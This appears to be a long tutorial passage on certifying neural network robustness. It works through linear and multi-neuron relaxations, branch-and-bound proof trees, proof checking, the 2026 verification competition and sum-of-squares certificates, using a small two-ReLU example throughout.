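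For the small network, both coefficients start at −1 and u/(u − l) is 1/2. Each unit therefore contributes −z/2 − 1, and the total is 2.5 − 2 − (z1 + z2)/2 = 0.5 − x1. Its minimum over the square is −0.5, the same as before.

The first two rows of the table are the rules of ordinary backpropagation, and only the unstable units differ. Wong and Kolter proved that the entire dual of the linear program is a network of this form that runs backwards. Its only free variables are the slopes α, and any slopes between 0 and 1 are feasible. They set each α to u/(u − l), so that the third and fourth rows multiply a by the same factor.

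*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) derives a similar procedure, CROWN, without using duality. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards through the network to the input. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. For each ReLU, it gives the lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. The earlier Fast-Lin method always used parallel lines, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's choice of α. With adaptive slopes, CROWN certified perturbations up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin and could handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

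Changing the margin in the example to 2.5 + h1 − h2, whose true minimum is 0.5, shows why the slope matters. The adversary now wants h1 to be small, so we replace h1 with its lower bound α·z1. A slope of 1/2 or less gives the exact bound, 0.5, but a slope of 1 gives only −0.5. We could not tell this from the unit alone, since with l = −2 and u = 2, slopes of 0 and 1 leave equal areas between the upper and lower bounds. Even IBP gives 0.5 here, better than the line with slope 1, because that line allows h1 to be negative.

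A method called α-CROWN avoids the problem by treating the slopes as variables and improving them by gradient ascent on the certified bound. In the example, it would start from a slope of 1 and move towards 1/2, because the bound rises as the slope falls. The α in α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, refers to the same slopes. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) still describes the triangle with an adjustable lower slope as the relaxation in state-of-the-art verifiers.

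All of this assumes that we know l and u for every unit. IBP can supply them, but the backward pass often gives tighter bounds. Starting with the first layer and working forwards, we treat each neuron in turn as the output and run one pass for its lower bound and another for its upper bound. Wong and Kolter call this the worst-scaling part of their method, but they point out that bounds that are too loose give the adversary too much "freedom" to choose activations in later layers that no input would produce.

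### How long the certificate is

The exact certificate for a 32×32-pixel colour image had 5^3072 lines. If a network with 10,000 ReLUs, all unstable, classifies the same image, the linear program has three inequalities and one equation for each ReLU, and two inequalities for each of the 3,072 brightness values. A certificate for the linear program is a list of 46,144 multipliers, one for each constraint.

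The bounds l and u must also be proved. Each of the 20,000 bounds can be proved with a certificate no longer than the final one, so the complete proof contains fewer than a billion numbers and would fit on a laptop. Its length grows roughly with the square of the number of units, whereas the exact list grows exponentially with the number of brightness values.

In practice, nobody has to store even this much. Once the slopes are known, the backward pass determines all the other multipliers. If every pass uses the same slopes, a checker can reconstruct the proof from 10,000 numbers. If the slopes come from a fixed formula, the checker only has to repeat the calculation. The saving makes the bound looser, but better multipliers might recover much of the lost tightness.

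### The convex barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that choosing better multipliers can achieve little. They first proved strong duality for the relaxed problem, meaning that the best certificate equals the relaxed minimum. So on the small network, no choice of multipliers on the triangle constraints can prove a bound above −0.5. Strong duality is standard for linear programs, but their theorem also covers curved relaxations of functions such as tanh.

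The dual that Dvijotham and colleagues use avoids triangles but has the same limit. It starts from the original problem and puts a multiplier directly on each equation h = ReLU(z). Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, its best bound equals that of the best relaxation that treats each unit separately. Salman and colleagues extended this result to other activation functions, including the sigmoid and some kinds of pooling.

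The reason is that fixing the multipliers splits the problem into separate parts. Each unit contributes a linear function of z and ReLU(z), which the adversary minimises over the bent line. A linear function has the same minimum on the bent line as on the smallest convex set containing it, which is the triangle. On the small network, the best multipliers leave each unit with the term z/2 − ReLU(z), whose minimum over −2 ≤ z ≤ 2 is −1, reached at both endpoints. The two units contribute −2 and the input contributes −1, so the bound is again 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.

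IBP, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's method therefore all face the same limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. To find out how much it matters in practice, they computed the best possible relaxation of this type, solving one linear program for the lower bound and one for the upper bound of every neuron. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

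The table shows some of their results for classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The PGD column gives the share of test images that the network misclassifies or for which PGD finds an attack. The last two columns give the share that each method could not certify. An exact verifier with a one-hour time limit gives a range for the true figure.

| Training | ε | PGD | Exact verifier | Best linear program | Wong and Kolter's bound |
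|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

For the network trained on attacks, solving all the linear programs exactly reduced the uncertified share by only about ten percentage points. The exact verifier showed that at least another 27% of the images were safe, but the best linear program could not certify them. The network in the last row was trained to have a good linear bound, so the relaxation fits it much better. The exact verifier finished on this network and showed that PGD had missed attacks on about 1% of the images and that the best linear program had failed to certify about 3% that were safe.

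In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues compared the largest perturbation they could certify with the smallest at which PGD succeeded, for ten images per data set. On digits, the PGD figure was 1.5 to 5 times larger for networks trained normally or on attacks, and less than 1.5 times larger for networks trained on the linear bound. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger. The true limit lies between the two, so a weak attack could account for part of this gap. But the best linear program improved only slightly on the quick backward pass, so most of the certificates' looseness comes from the relaxation and not from poorly chosen multipliers.

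### Relaxing several neurons together

The small network shows where the triangles lose precision. Their upper sides add up to

h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2.

A verifier that treats the units separately cannot lower the right-hand side, because the inequality has to hold for every pair of values between −2 and 2, and at z1 = z2 = 2 both sides equal 4. But no input produces that pair. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, the sum and the difference must both lie between −2 and 2. The pairs that inputs can produce therefore fill only a diamond inside the square, and the corners of the square, where the triangles are tight, all lie outside it.

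A multi-neuron relaxation makes use of such facts. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced one called k-ReLU, and their worked example happens to have the same first layer as the small network. The method takes a group of k units and bounds various sums and differences of their inputs. For each combination of active and inactive units, it then works out which values the group can take. Finally, it computes the smallest convex set that contains all these cases. For the pair in the example, this produces a new inequality:

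h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2.

We can check the new inequality case by case. If both units are active, it reduces to z1 + z2 ≤ 2. If only the first is active, it becomes z1 − z2 ≤ 2, and if only the second is, z2 − z1 ≤ 2. If neither is active, it becomes −z1 − z2 ≤ 2. All four hold on the diamond. The right-hand side of the new inequality equals 1 + x1, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, and this bound is exact.

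These are the same four cases as in the first section's table, but here the verifier checks them only once. It then adds the new inequality to the linear program as another constraint with its own multiplier. In a network with 100 such pairs, the verifier would check 400 small cases, while a table covering the whole network could need 4^100 rows.

A group of k units has 2^k cases, and the time needed to compute their convex envelope can also grow exponentially with k. Singh and colleagues therefore compute it directly only for groups of two or three, and approximate larger groups by combining smaller ones. They tested the method on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 units, measuring the volume of the box that encloses all its possible outputs. The volume fell from about 4.5 × 10^14 with single units to 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. The box has ten dimensions,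 one for each digit, so its sides were on average about five times shorter with pairs and eight times shorter with groups of three than with single units.

A verifier can also save time by relaxing only a few neurons jointly. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) choose these neurons with rules that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split into cases, since those neurons tend to have loose triangle relaxations. They added the method to Marabou and tested it on robustness questions about digit classifiers. It solved 49% more questions than the basic version and took 17% less time. They compared it only with other methods in Marabou, not with verifiers such as α,β-CROWN.

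The gap between the real pairs and the box around them grows if the adversary's allowed set is a ball instead of a box. In an ℓ2 ball, the squared changes to the inputs add up to at most ε². The corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for 3,072 brightness values. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a box, α-CROWN's linear bounds on a ReLU layer are already as tight as possible. The looseness comes from the box, which contains combinations of z's that no input produces. The paper's method tracks how each layer's weights stretch and rotate the ball, using a simplified form of semidefinite programming. On five networks not trained to be easy to verify in this way, it raised certified accuracy (the share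 of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust) by between 17% and 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Joint relaxations remove the barrier for the small network because everything after its two ReLUs is linear. As with the 100 switches in the previous section, allowing averages of real states doesn't help an adversary with a linear objective. Allowing them can help the adversary if more ReLUs follow.

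Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a simple example. The first layer of their network has two ReLUs with outputs h1 and h2. On the allowed inputs, this layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but never (1, 1), because h1 + h2 is at most 1 whenever both units are active. The rest of the network computes

|h1 − 1| + |h2 − 1|,

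using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The true minimum is 1. But (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex set that contains the real outputs of the first layer also contains (1, 1). If the relaxation handles one layer at a time, the adversary can choose this point and bring the final output down to 0. Relaxing every unit in the layer jointly doesn't prevent this.

Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Constraints that span several layers don't solve the problem either. Mao and colleagues proved that for any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, even the best relaxation that considers that many consecutive layers at once fails on some network. Their construction inserts layers that copy their inputs, until the two halves of the network are too far apart for any one constraint to connect them. Unlike the hardness results in the previous section,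 this result doesn't depend on any assumption about NP and coNP, and it applies even to relaxations that would take exponential time to compute. All the proofs have machine-checked versions in Lean.

The result concerns the worst case over networks, and joint relaxations can still give exact bounds where single-neuron ones cannot. One example is the maximum of two inputs between 0 and 1, which a network can compute as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). Its largest value is 1, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. Earlier work had shown that no single-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function. The joint relaxation gives the exact bound of 1 because it uses the fact that x1 − x2 is at most 1 − x2.

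Mao and colleagues also proved that every ReLU network has an equivalent version for which the best layer-by-layer joint relaxation gives exact bounds, but their construction requires knowing those bounds in advance. A more practical option is to divide the problem into cases and relax each one separately. With their stopping rules, joint relaxations never need more cases than single-neuron relaxations in the worst splitting order, and for some networks they need exponentially fewer.

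## Splitting a proof into cases

The triangle relaxation is loose because it lets the adversary treat a ReLU as partly active and partly inactive. A verifier can prevent this for one unit at a time by considering two cases separately. In one, the unit's input z is zero or more and its output h equals z. In the other, z is zero or less and h is 0. The unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a triangle. Every real input belongs to at least one case, so the split doesn't exclude any real attacks.

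Branch and bound repeats this step as often as necessary. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original problem, and works through it as follows:

1. Take a case from the list and use a relaxation to compute a lower bound on its margin.
2. If the bound is above zero, close the case.
3. Otherwise, search for a real attack, and stop if one turns up.
4. If the search fails, choose an unstable unit, split the case in two and put both halves on the list.

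If the list becomes empty, the network is safe. The splits form a tree, and each leaf is a closed case with its own certificate.

The process always ends, because once every unit is fixed, the case is a linear program that needs no relaxation. But with N unstable units, the tree can have up to 2^N leaves, and unless NP equals coNP, no way of choosing the splits keeps the tree polynomial in size for every safe network.

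Many branches close much earlier. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer give an example with four ReLUs, which has 16 combinations of active and inactive units but a proof with only four leaves. One leaf covers all eight combinations in which the fourth unit is inactive. A case can also close because its constraints contradict each other, so no input produces that combination.

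### Three leaves for the small network

In the small network from the first section, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2. The triangle relaxation proves only that the margin is at least −0.5.

Suppose we split on h1 first. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0. Since h2 is at most 2, h1 + h2 is also at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this case needs no further splitting.

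If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, then h1 = x1 + x2. The triangle for h2 is the same as before, so

h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2) + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 = 1 + 3·x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 3.

The bound on the margin in this case is still −0.5. The adversary reaches it at the corner (1, 1), where the true value of h2 is 0 but the triangle relaxation allows 1. A tree's bound is the lowest bound among its leaves, so the first split has made the proof longer without tightening the bound.

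A second split, on h2, fixes this. If h2 is inactive, h1 + h2 = x1 + x2, and if it is active, h1 + h2 = 2·x1. Neither can exceed 2. The tree now has three leaves, and each proves the exact bound of 0.5:

| Leaf | Margin | The same margin, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| h1 inactive | 2.5 − h2 | 0.5 + (1 + (x1 − x2)/2 − h2) + ½(1 − x1) + ½(1 + x2) |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 + (1 − x1) + (1 − x2) |
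| both active | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 + 2(1 − x1) |

Full enumeration took four rows, and this table has three. The first row replaces two of the old ones because the triangle covers both states of h2, and the last two are unchanged. In a larger network, a leaf that leaves k units unsplit can replace up to 2^k rows.

Each split also adds a constraint on the adversary, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which can have its own multiplier. These multipliers are all zero in the example, but in general they help tighten the bound. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to them.

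The verifier can split the input box instead of the units, which works well when there are few inputs. Duong and colleagues left the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, out of their tests because verifiers could solve them without splitting on units. In the small network, however, no finite number of boxes gives the exact bound. The unit h2 switches along the diagonal x1 = x2, and any box containing the corner (1, 1) also contains part of this diagonal. If that box is a square with sides of length δ ≤ 1, its bound is 0.5 − δ/2. This proves safety for any δ below 1, but it never reaches 0.5.

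The three leaves together prove that h1 + h2 ≤ 2 on the whole square. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a rule for merging the bounds from several cases into one such inequality. The verifier could then use the inequality as a constraint in later parts of the proof without repeating the split.

### Checking a leaf with Farkas' lemma

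To close a leaf, the verifier can add the failure condition m ≤ 0 to the leaf's constraints and show that the resulting system has no solution. Farkas' lemma describes what such a proof looks like. A system of linear inequalities Av ≤ b has no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers y such that

- no entry of y is negative,
- yᵀA = 0, so all the variables cancel when we add up the multiplied inequalities, and
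- yᵀb < 0, so what remains is a false statement of the form 0 ≤ (a negative number).

Such a list rules out any solution, since a solution would satisfy every inequality and therefore their sum. Conversely, by the lemma, every contradictory system has such a list.

For the leaf where h1 is inactive, the failure condition is 2.5 − h2 ≤ 0, and the proof is:

| Multiplier | Constraint | Where it comes from |
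|---|---|---|
| 1 | −h2 ≤ −2.5 | the supposed failure |
| 1 | h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1 | upper side of the triangle for h2 |
| ½ | x1 ≤ 1 | input box |
| ½ | −x2 ≤ 1 | input box |
| **Sum** | **0 ≤ −0.5** | |

The last three multipliers are the same as in the leaf's certificate above, and the sum differs from zero by exactly the certified margin. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a checker that tests the three conditions in turn using exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the result. The paper also proves that a contradictory system in d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. This leaf has three variables (x1, x2 and h2), and its certificate has four non-zero multipliers.

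The verifier Marabou uses a version of the lemma that needs fewer multipliers. It writes the problem as a set of equations with upper and lower bounds on each variable, and stores multipliers only for the equations. The checker combines the equations into one, then uses the bounds to find the largest value its left side can take. For instance, the equations for the leaf where both units are active combine into m + 2x1 − 2.5 = 0. If m ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 1, the left side is at most −0.5, so it cannot be zero.

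A certificate can also save work elsewhere in the tree. If the contradiction in one leaf depends only on units 3 and 8 being active, the verifier can skip every other case in which both are active. Logic solvers have long used this technique, called clause learning. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) added it to a verifier built on Marabou. The verifier uses each leaf's multipliers to identify which splits the contradiction depends on.

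### Proof trees with all their multipliers

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced Marabou's method for writing such proofs. As Marabou searches, it builds a copy of its search tree and attaches a vector of multipliers to each leaf. The checker confirms that each split covers both states of a unit and tests each leaf's vector. It does no division, which helps keep rounding errors small. If a rounding error led Marabou to close a leaf wrongly, the leaf fails the check and the user gets a warning.

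The proofs also contain lemmas, which are bounds that Marabou derives without splitting. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input must also be at most 5, even if the previous bound on the input was 7. A vector of multipliers can prove the bound on the output, but the step from output to input needs a separate rule because a ReLU is not linear. Lemmas can show that a unit is always active or always inactive, so the verifier doesn't have to split on it.

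Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, and many turn out to be unnecessary. Isac and colleagues removed more than four fifths of the vectors from the average proof for the aircraft networks. A proof needs every leaf, so all the vectors they removed belonged to lemmas.

After deleting the lemmas that no later step uses, their method looks for leaves whose sum is further below zero than necessary. In the leaf above, the sum was −0.5. If a lemma had contributed −0.3 of this, the verifier could go back to the looser bound it had before the lemma, and the sum would still be −0.2. One version of the method removes the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, for as long as the sum stays below zero. The leaf's bound becomes looser, but it still proves that the network is safe.

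Isac and colleagues tested the method on six groups of networks. Their preferred version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by about 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer on five groups and was slightly faster on the sixth. The table gives averages for the groups other than the aircraft networks.

| Task | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
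|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Classifying wines | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Classifying sentences | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Classifying handwritten digits | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s |
| Steering a robot | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |

Checking a proof isn't always faster than finding it. Before minimisation, Marabou took an average of 1,278 seconds to verify a property of the digit classifier, and its checker took 1,633 seconds to confirm the proof.

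Smaller proofs also helped the verifier finish. With 16 gigabytes of memory, the original version ran out on 57 of 180 questions about the aircraft networks and proved 82 properties. Deleting only the unused lemmas prevented all the memory failures and raised the number of properties proved to 107, although the verifier then ran out of time on 29 questions. The more thorough versions spent longer on minimisation and proved 96 and 104 properties.

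All of these networks are small, because Isac and colleagues could include only benchmarks that the proof-producing version of Marabou handles reasonably well. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, besides using memory, recording a proof requires the verifier to switch off some optimisations because they have no corresponding proof rule. The paper proposes proving the property on a simplified, abstract version of the network, which should make proofs more compact. Linking such a proof back to the original network remains a challenge.

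### Proofs that list only the splits

A proof in APTP, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's format, is a list of leaves, and each leaf lists which units are active and which are inactive. The proof contains no multipliers, so the checker must itself prove that each leaf contains no failure. It does this by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has one such variable for each undecided unit, equal to 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not.

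These proofs are short. In tests on 16 image classifiers with up to 3,920 neurons, Duong and colleagues found that proofs from α,β-CROWN averaged 230 leaves and those from their own verifier, NeuralSAT, averaged 95. But NeuralSAT's leaves were harder to check, averaging 601 undecided units compared with 414 for α,β-CROWN. In the extreme case, a proof could have a single leaf, and the checker would have to solve the whole verification problem itself.

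The checker is nevertheless fast enough to be useful. On 400 robustness problems, with 1,000 seconds for verification and checking together, NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363, while Marabou and its checker completed 70. Much of this difference could come from the verifiers rather than the checkers. In a fairer comparison, on the 54 problems that Marabou had verified, Marabou's checker took up to 785 seconds and the new one took at most 38.

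The checker is fast partly because it shortens the proof as it goes. After confirming a leaf, it tries to prove the case one level above directly. If this works, it can skip the rest of that branch. Some of the trees had more than 10,000 leaves, but according to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, this trick and a method for fixing more units in advance left fewer than 1,000 to check in every tree.

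The drawback is that users have to trust more software. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier, but it relies on the commercial solver Gurobi to decide every leaf. The proofs don't include the information needed to check Gurobi's answers by hand.

PICID gives the checker much less to do. It writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, and an independent program called Carcara checks each step in exact arithmetic. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave a wrong answer to one question, and the failed proof pointed to the steps that could have caused the error. However, the proofs don't cover PICID's preprocessing, which turns the network and the property into equations, so the check would not reveal a mistake there.

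### The 2026 verification competition

The annual neural network verification competition shows how well branch and bound works without proof recording. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools again combined branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks, ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The benchmarks covered image classifiers, aircraft, power grids, malware detection and medical chatbots.

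The benchmarks varied in size from 12 problems to 1,080. To give them equal weight, the organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 out of 2,400.

A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for attacks with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and gives up rather than splitting if neither proves the property. It came much closer to the winner at finding attacks than at proving safety, with 1,007 counterexamples (85% of the winner's total) and 544 proofs (27%). Splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, since SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and entered only 17 of the benchmarks.

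The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites the networks in existing problems so that they compute the same function but have more unstable units. For instance, the output z of an always-active unit equals c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) for any number c. If c lies inside the range of z, both of the new units are unstable. The real attacks stay the same, but the relaxed adversary can exploit two new triangles, and the verifier may have to split on the new units.

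### Safety claims without proofs

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer, despite the heavy penalty. Agate gave 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58, while the other five gave between 1 and 14 each. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how often a tool wrongly declared a network safe. Agate's developer, for example, reported a last-minute bug in the code that prepares its counterexamples.

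The organisers can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but if every tool misses a real failure, all of them can earn points for wrongly reporting that the network is safe.

Two benchmarks address this problem with networks whose correct answers are known in advance. SoundnessBench, the benchmark with planted failures from the first section, has 60 problems about two image-sized networks. SAT ReLU has 100 problems, each a 3-SAT formula translated into a network with one hidden layer, much like Sälzer and Lange's construction in the section on exact certificates. Half of the formulas have a solution. These benchmarks can expose a bug that affects the problems they contain, but a tool that passes them may still be wrong on other problems. Ladner and colleagues mention judging tools directly against known answers only as something to explore in future competitions.

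SobolBox shows how little evidence a safety claim currently needs. It samples inputs, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports that the network is safe if the outputs it has found leave no room for a failure. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The competition organisers nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 correct safety results and recorded only two incorrect results of any kind. It may well have been right nearly every time, but these verdicts would have earned no points if the competition had required certificates.

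The runner-up, Vibecheck, is another reason to want certificates. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. If AI tools can produce a competitive verifier this quickly, people will probably rely increasingly on code that no human has read closely.

Requiring proofs for every problem is not yet practical. α,β-CROWN can already write proofs in the APTP format, but Duong and colleagues' checker handles only ordinary fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The competition also includes transformers, sigmoid units and networks far larger than any they tested.

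Even a checked proof would usually describe an idealised network that computes with exact real numbers, as Isac and colleagues acknowledge. The deployed network rounds its results, so it could fail on an input where the exact margin is positive but tiny. Counterexamples are less affected, because the organisers test them by running the network in real software. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* argues that verifiers should either work on the actual program or guarantee that their results carry over to it.

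## Sum-of-squares certificates and pseudodistributions

Branch and bound removes looseness by splitting the problem into cases. A verifier can also keep a single case and use a stronger kind of proof. The certificates described so far add up linear inequalities. A sum-of-squares proof can also multiply variables, and it relies on the fact that the square of a real number is never negative.

Suppose we want to show that a polynomial P0(x) is at least φ whenever the polynomials P1(x), …, Pm(x) are all zero. A sum-of-squares proof is an identity

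P0(x) − φ = (a sum of squares of polynomials) + Q1(x)·P1(x) + … + Qm(x)·Pm(x).

The multipliers Q can be any polynomials. At an allowed x, every product on the right is zero and every square is at least zero, so P0(x) ≥ φ. An inequality constraint can appear too, as long as its multiplier is never negative. To prove an upper bound, we write the bound minus the objective in the same form. For example, Barak and Steurer (2014), in *Sum-of-Squares Proofs and the Quest toward Optimal Algorithms*, show that ab is at most a²/2 + b²/2 because the difference is ½(a − b)². A reader can check any such proof by expanding both sides and comparing coefficients.

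### Moments instead of inputs

Let a, b and c each be 1 or −1. At least two of them must agree, so ab + bc + ca is never below −1. A proof that uses only squares of linear expressions gives a slightly weaker bound:

ab + bc + ca = −1.5 + ½(a + b + c)² + ½(1 − a²) + ½(1 − b²) + ½(1 − c²).

The last three terms are zero, so the sum is at least −1.5.

The adversary in this relaxation doesn't choose values for a, b and c. It supplies a list of averages, as if it had drawn the three numbers from some probability distribution. Here it can put the averages of a, b and c at 0, those of a², b² and c² at 1, and those of ab, bc and ca at −0.5. The last three add up to −1.5, which no distribution over 1 and −1 can achieve. But the list passes every test that a proof of this kind can apply. The average of (u + pa + qb + rc)², calculated from the list, is

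u² + ½(p − q)² + ½(q − r)² + ½(p − r)²,

which is never negative, whatever u, p, q and r are.

Such a list is called a pseudodistribution, and its entries are called moments. Formally, a pseudodistribution of degree k assigns a number Ẽ[P] to every polynomial P of degree at most k. The assignment must be linear, with Ẽ[1] = 1 and Ẽ[P²] ≥ 0 for every P of degree at most k/2. It satisfies a constraint Pᵢ = 0 if Ẽ[Q·Pᵢ] = 0 for every polynomial Q such that Q·Pᵢ has degree at most k.

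Every real attack x is also a pseudodistribution, with Ẽ[P] = P(x), so this is a relaxation. Applying Ẽ to both sides of a sum-of-squares proof gives

Ẽ[P0] − φ = Ẽ[the squares] + 0 ≥ 0,

which is weak duality again. Barak and Steurer also prove a converse, provided the constraints explicitly keep the variables bounded. For each degree, a system of polynomial equations then has either a sum-of-squares refutation or a pseudodistribution that satisfies it, and never both.

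### Raising the degree

With squares of quadratic expressions, the bound for a, b and c becomes exact. Since a², b² and c² are all 1, expanding the right-hand side confirms that

1 + ab + bc + ca = ¼(1 + ab + bc + ca)².

This proof has degree 4, so to withstand it the adversary would have to supply moments up to degree 4. The averages above make that impossible, because the left side would average −0.5 while the right side must average at least zero.

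Each increase in degree adds conditions that the adversary's moments must satisfy, so the certified bound can only rise or stay the same. Hilbert showed in 1888 that some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. But if a proof may also use multiples of the constraints, every system of polynomial equations without a real solution has a refutation of some degree. For n variables that each equal 1 or −1, degree 2n is always enough, though a proof of that degree can be about as long as a list of all 2^n settings.

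The number of moments of degree at most k in n variables grows roughly as n^k when k is fixed. The network in the earlier example had 10,000 ReLUs and 3,072 brightness values, and its linear program had 46,144 constraints. With one variable for each brightness value and each ReLU, there are about 85 million moments up to degree 2 and about 1.2 quadrillion up to degree 4.

A computer finds these proofs by semidefinite programming. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. A polynomial p is a sum of squares exactly when p(x) = m(x)ᵀMm(x) for some positive semidefinite M, where m(x) is the vector of monomials of up to half the degree of p. Finding a proof therefore means finding such a matrix whose entries satisfy certain linear equations. Barak and Steurer give a running time of n^O(k), times a factor that depends on the number of constraints.

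### A ReLU as a quadratic equation

To use this on a neural network, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced each ReLU h = max(z, 0) with three conditions:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h(h − z) = 0

The equation makes h equal to 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. An input range l ≤ x ≤ u becomes the quadratic inequality (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. These conditions describe the network exactly, with nothing relaxed yet.

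The relaxed adversary then chooses a matrix containing an average for every variable and every product of two variables. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, and its entries must satisfy the conditions above. In a real run of the network, each product entry equals the product of the two variables' values, but the adversary's matrix doesn't have to satisfy this equality.

For a single ReLU, the triangle from the linear relaxation can be tighter than the semidefinite relaxation. If z lies between −1 and 4 and its average is 0, the triangle allows the average of h to be at most 0.8, while the semidefinite conditions allow it to be 1. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage comes from products that involve several units.

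### The small network at degree 2

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this advantage with the same two units as the small network, h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2), where z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. They plot the two relaxations, and here we can also calculate the bounds exactly. Since ReLU(z) is half of z + |z|,

h1 + h2 = x1 + ½(|z1| + |z2|).

As x1 is at most 1, everything depends on how large |z1| + |z2| can be. The linear relaxation uses only the fact that each of z1 and z2 lies between −2 and 2. A degree-2 proof can also use

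z1² + z2² = 2x1² + 2x2² ≤ 4,

which confines the pair (z1, z2) to a disc of radius 2. The pairs that real inputs produce fill the diamond inside this disc.

| Allowed pairs (z1, z2) | Largest sum of absolute values | Bound on h1 + h2 | Bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square (linear relaxation) | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Disc (degree 2) | 2√2 ≈ 2.828 | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 | 0.086 |
| Diamond (real inputs) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

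The degree-2 bound is looser than the true worst case but still positive, so it proves the network safe without splitting on either unit.

To write this as a sum-of-squares certificate, let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Adding the two ReLU equations gives (s² + d²)/2 = s·x1 + d·x2. The certificate is then

1 + √2 − s = 0.854(1 − x1²) + 0.354(1 − x2²) + 0.707(s·x1 + d·x2 − (s² + d²)/2)
+ 1.207(1 − 0.414s)² + 0.854(x1 − 0.414s)² + 0.354(x2 − d)².

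The first line contains the constraints and their multipliers, and the second contains the squares. Before rounding, 0.854 is (2 + √2)/4, 0.354 is √2/4, 0.707 is 1/√2, 1.207 is (1 + √2)/2 and 0.414 is √2 − 1. With these values the identity is exact, as a comparison of the coefficients confirms:

| Term | From the constraints | From the squares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1.207 | 1.207 | 2.414 |
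| s | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| x1² | −0.854 | 0.854 | 0 |
| x2² | −0.354 | 0.354 | 0 |
| s·x1 | 0.707 | −0.707 | 0 |
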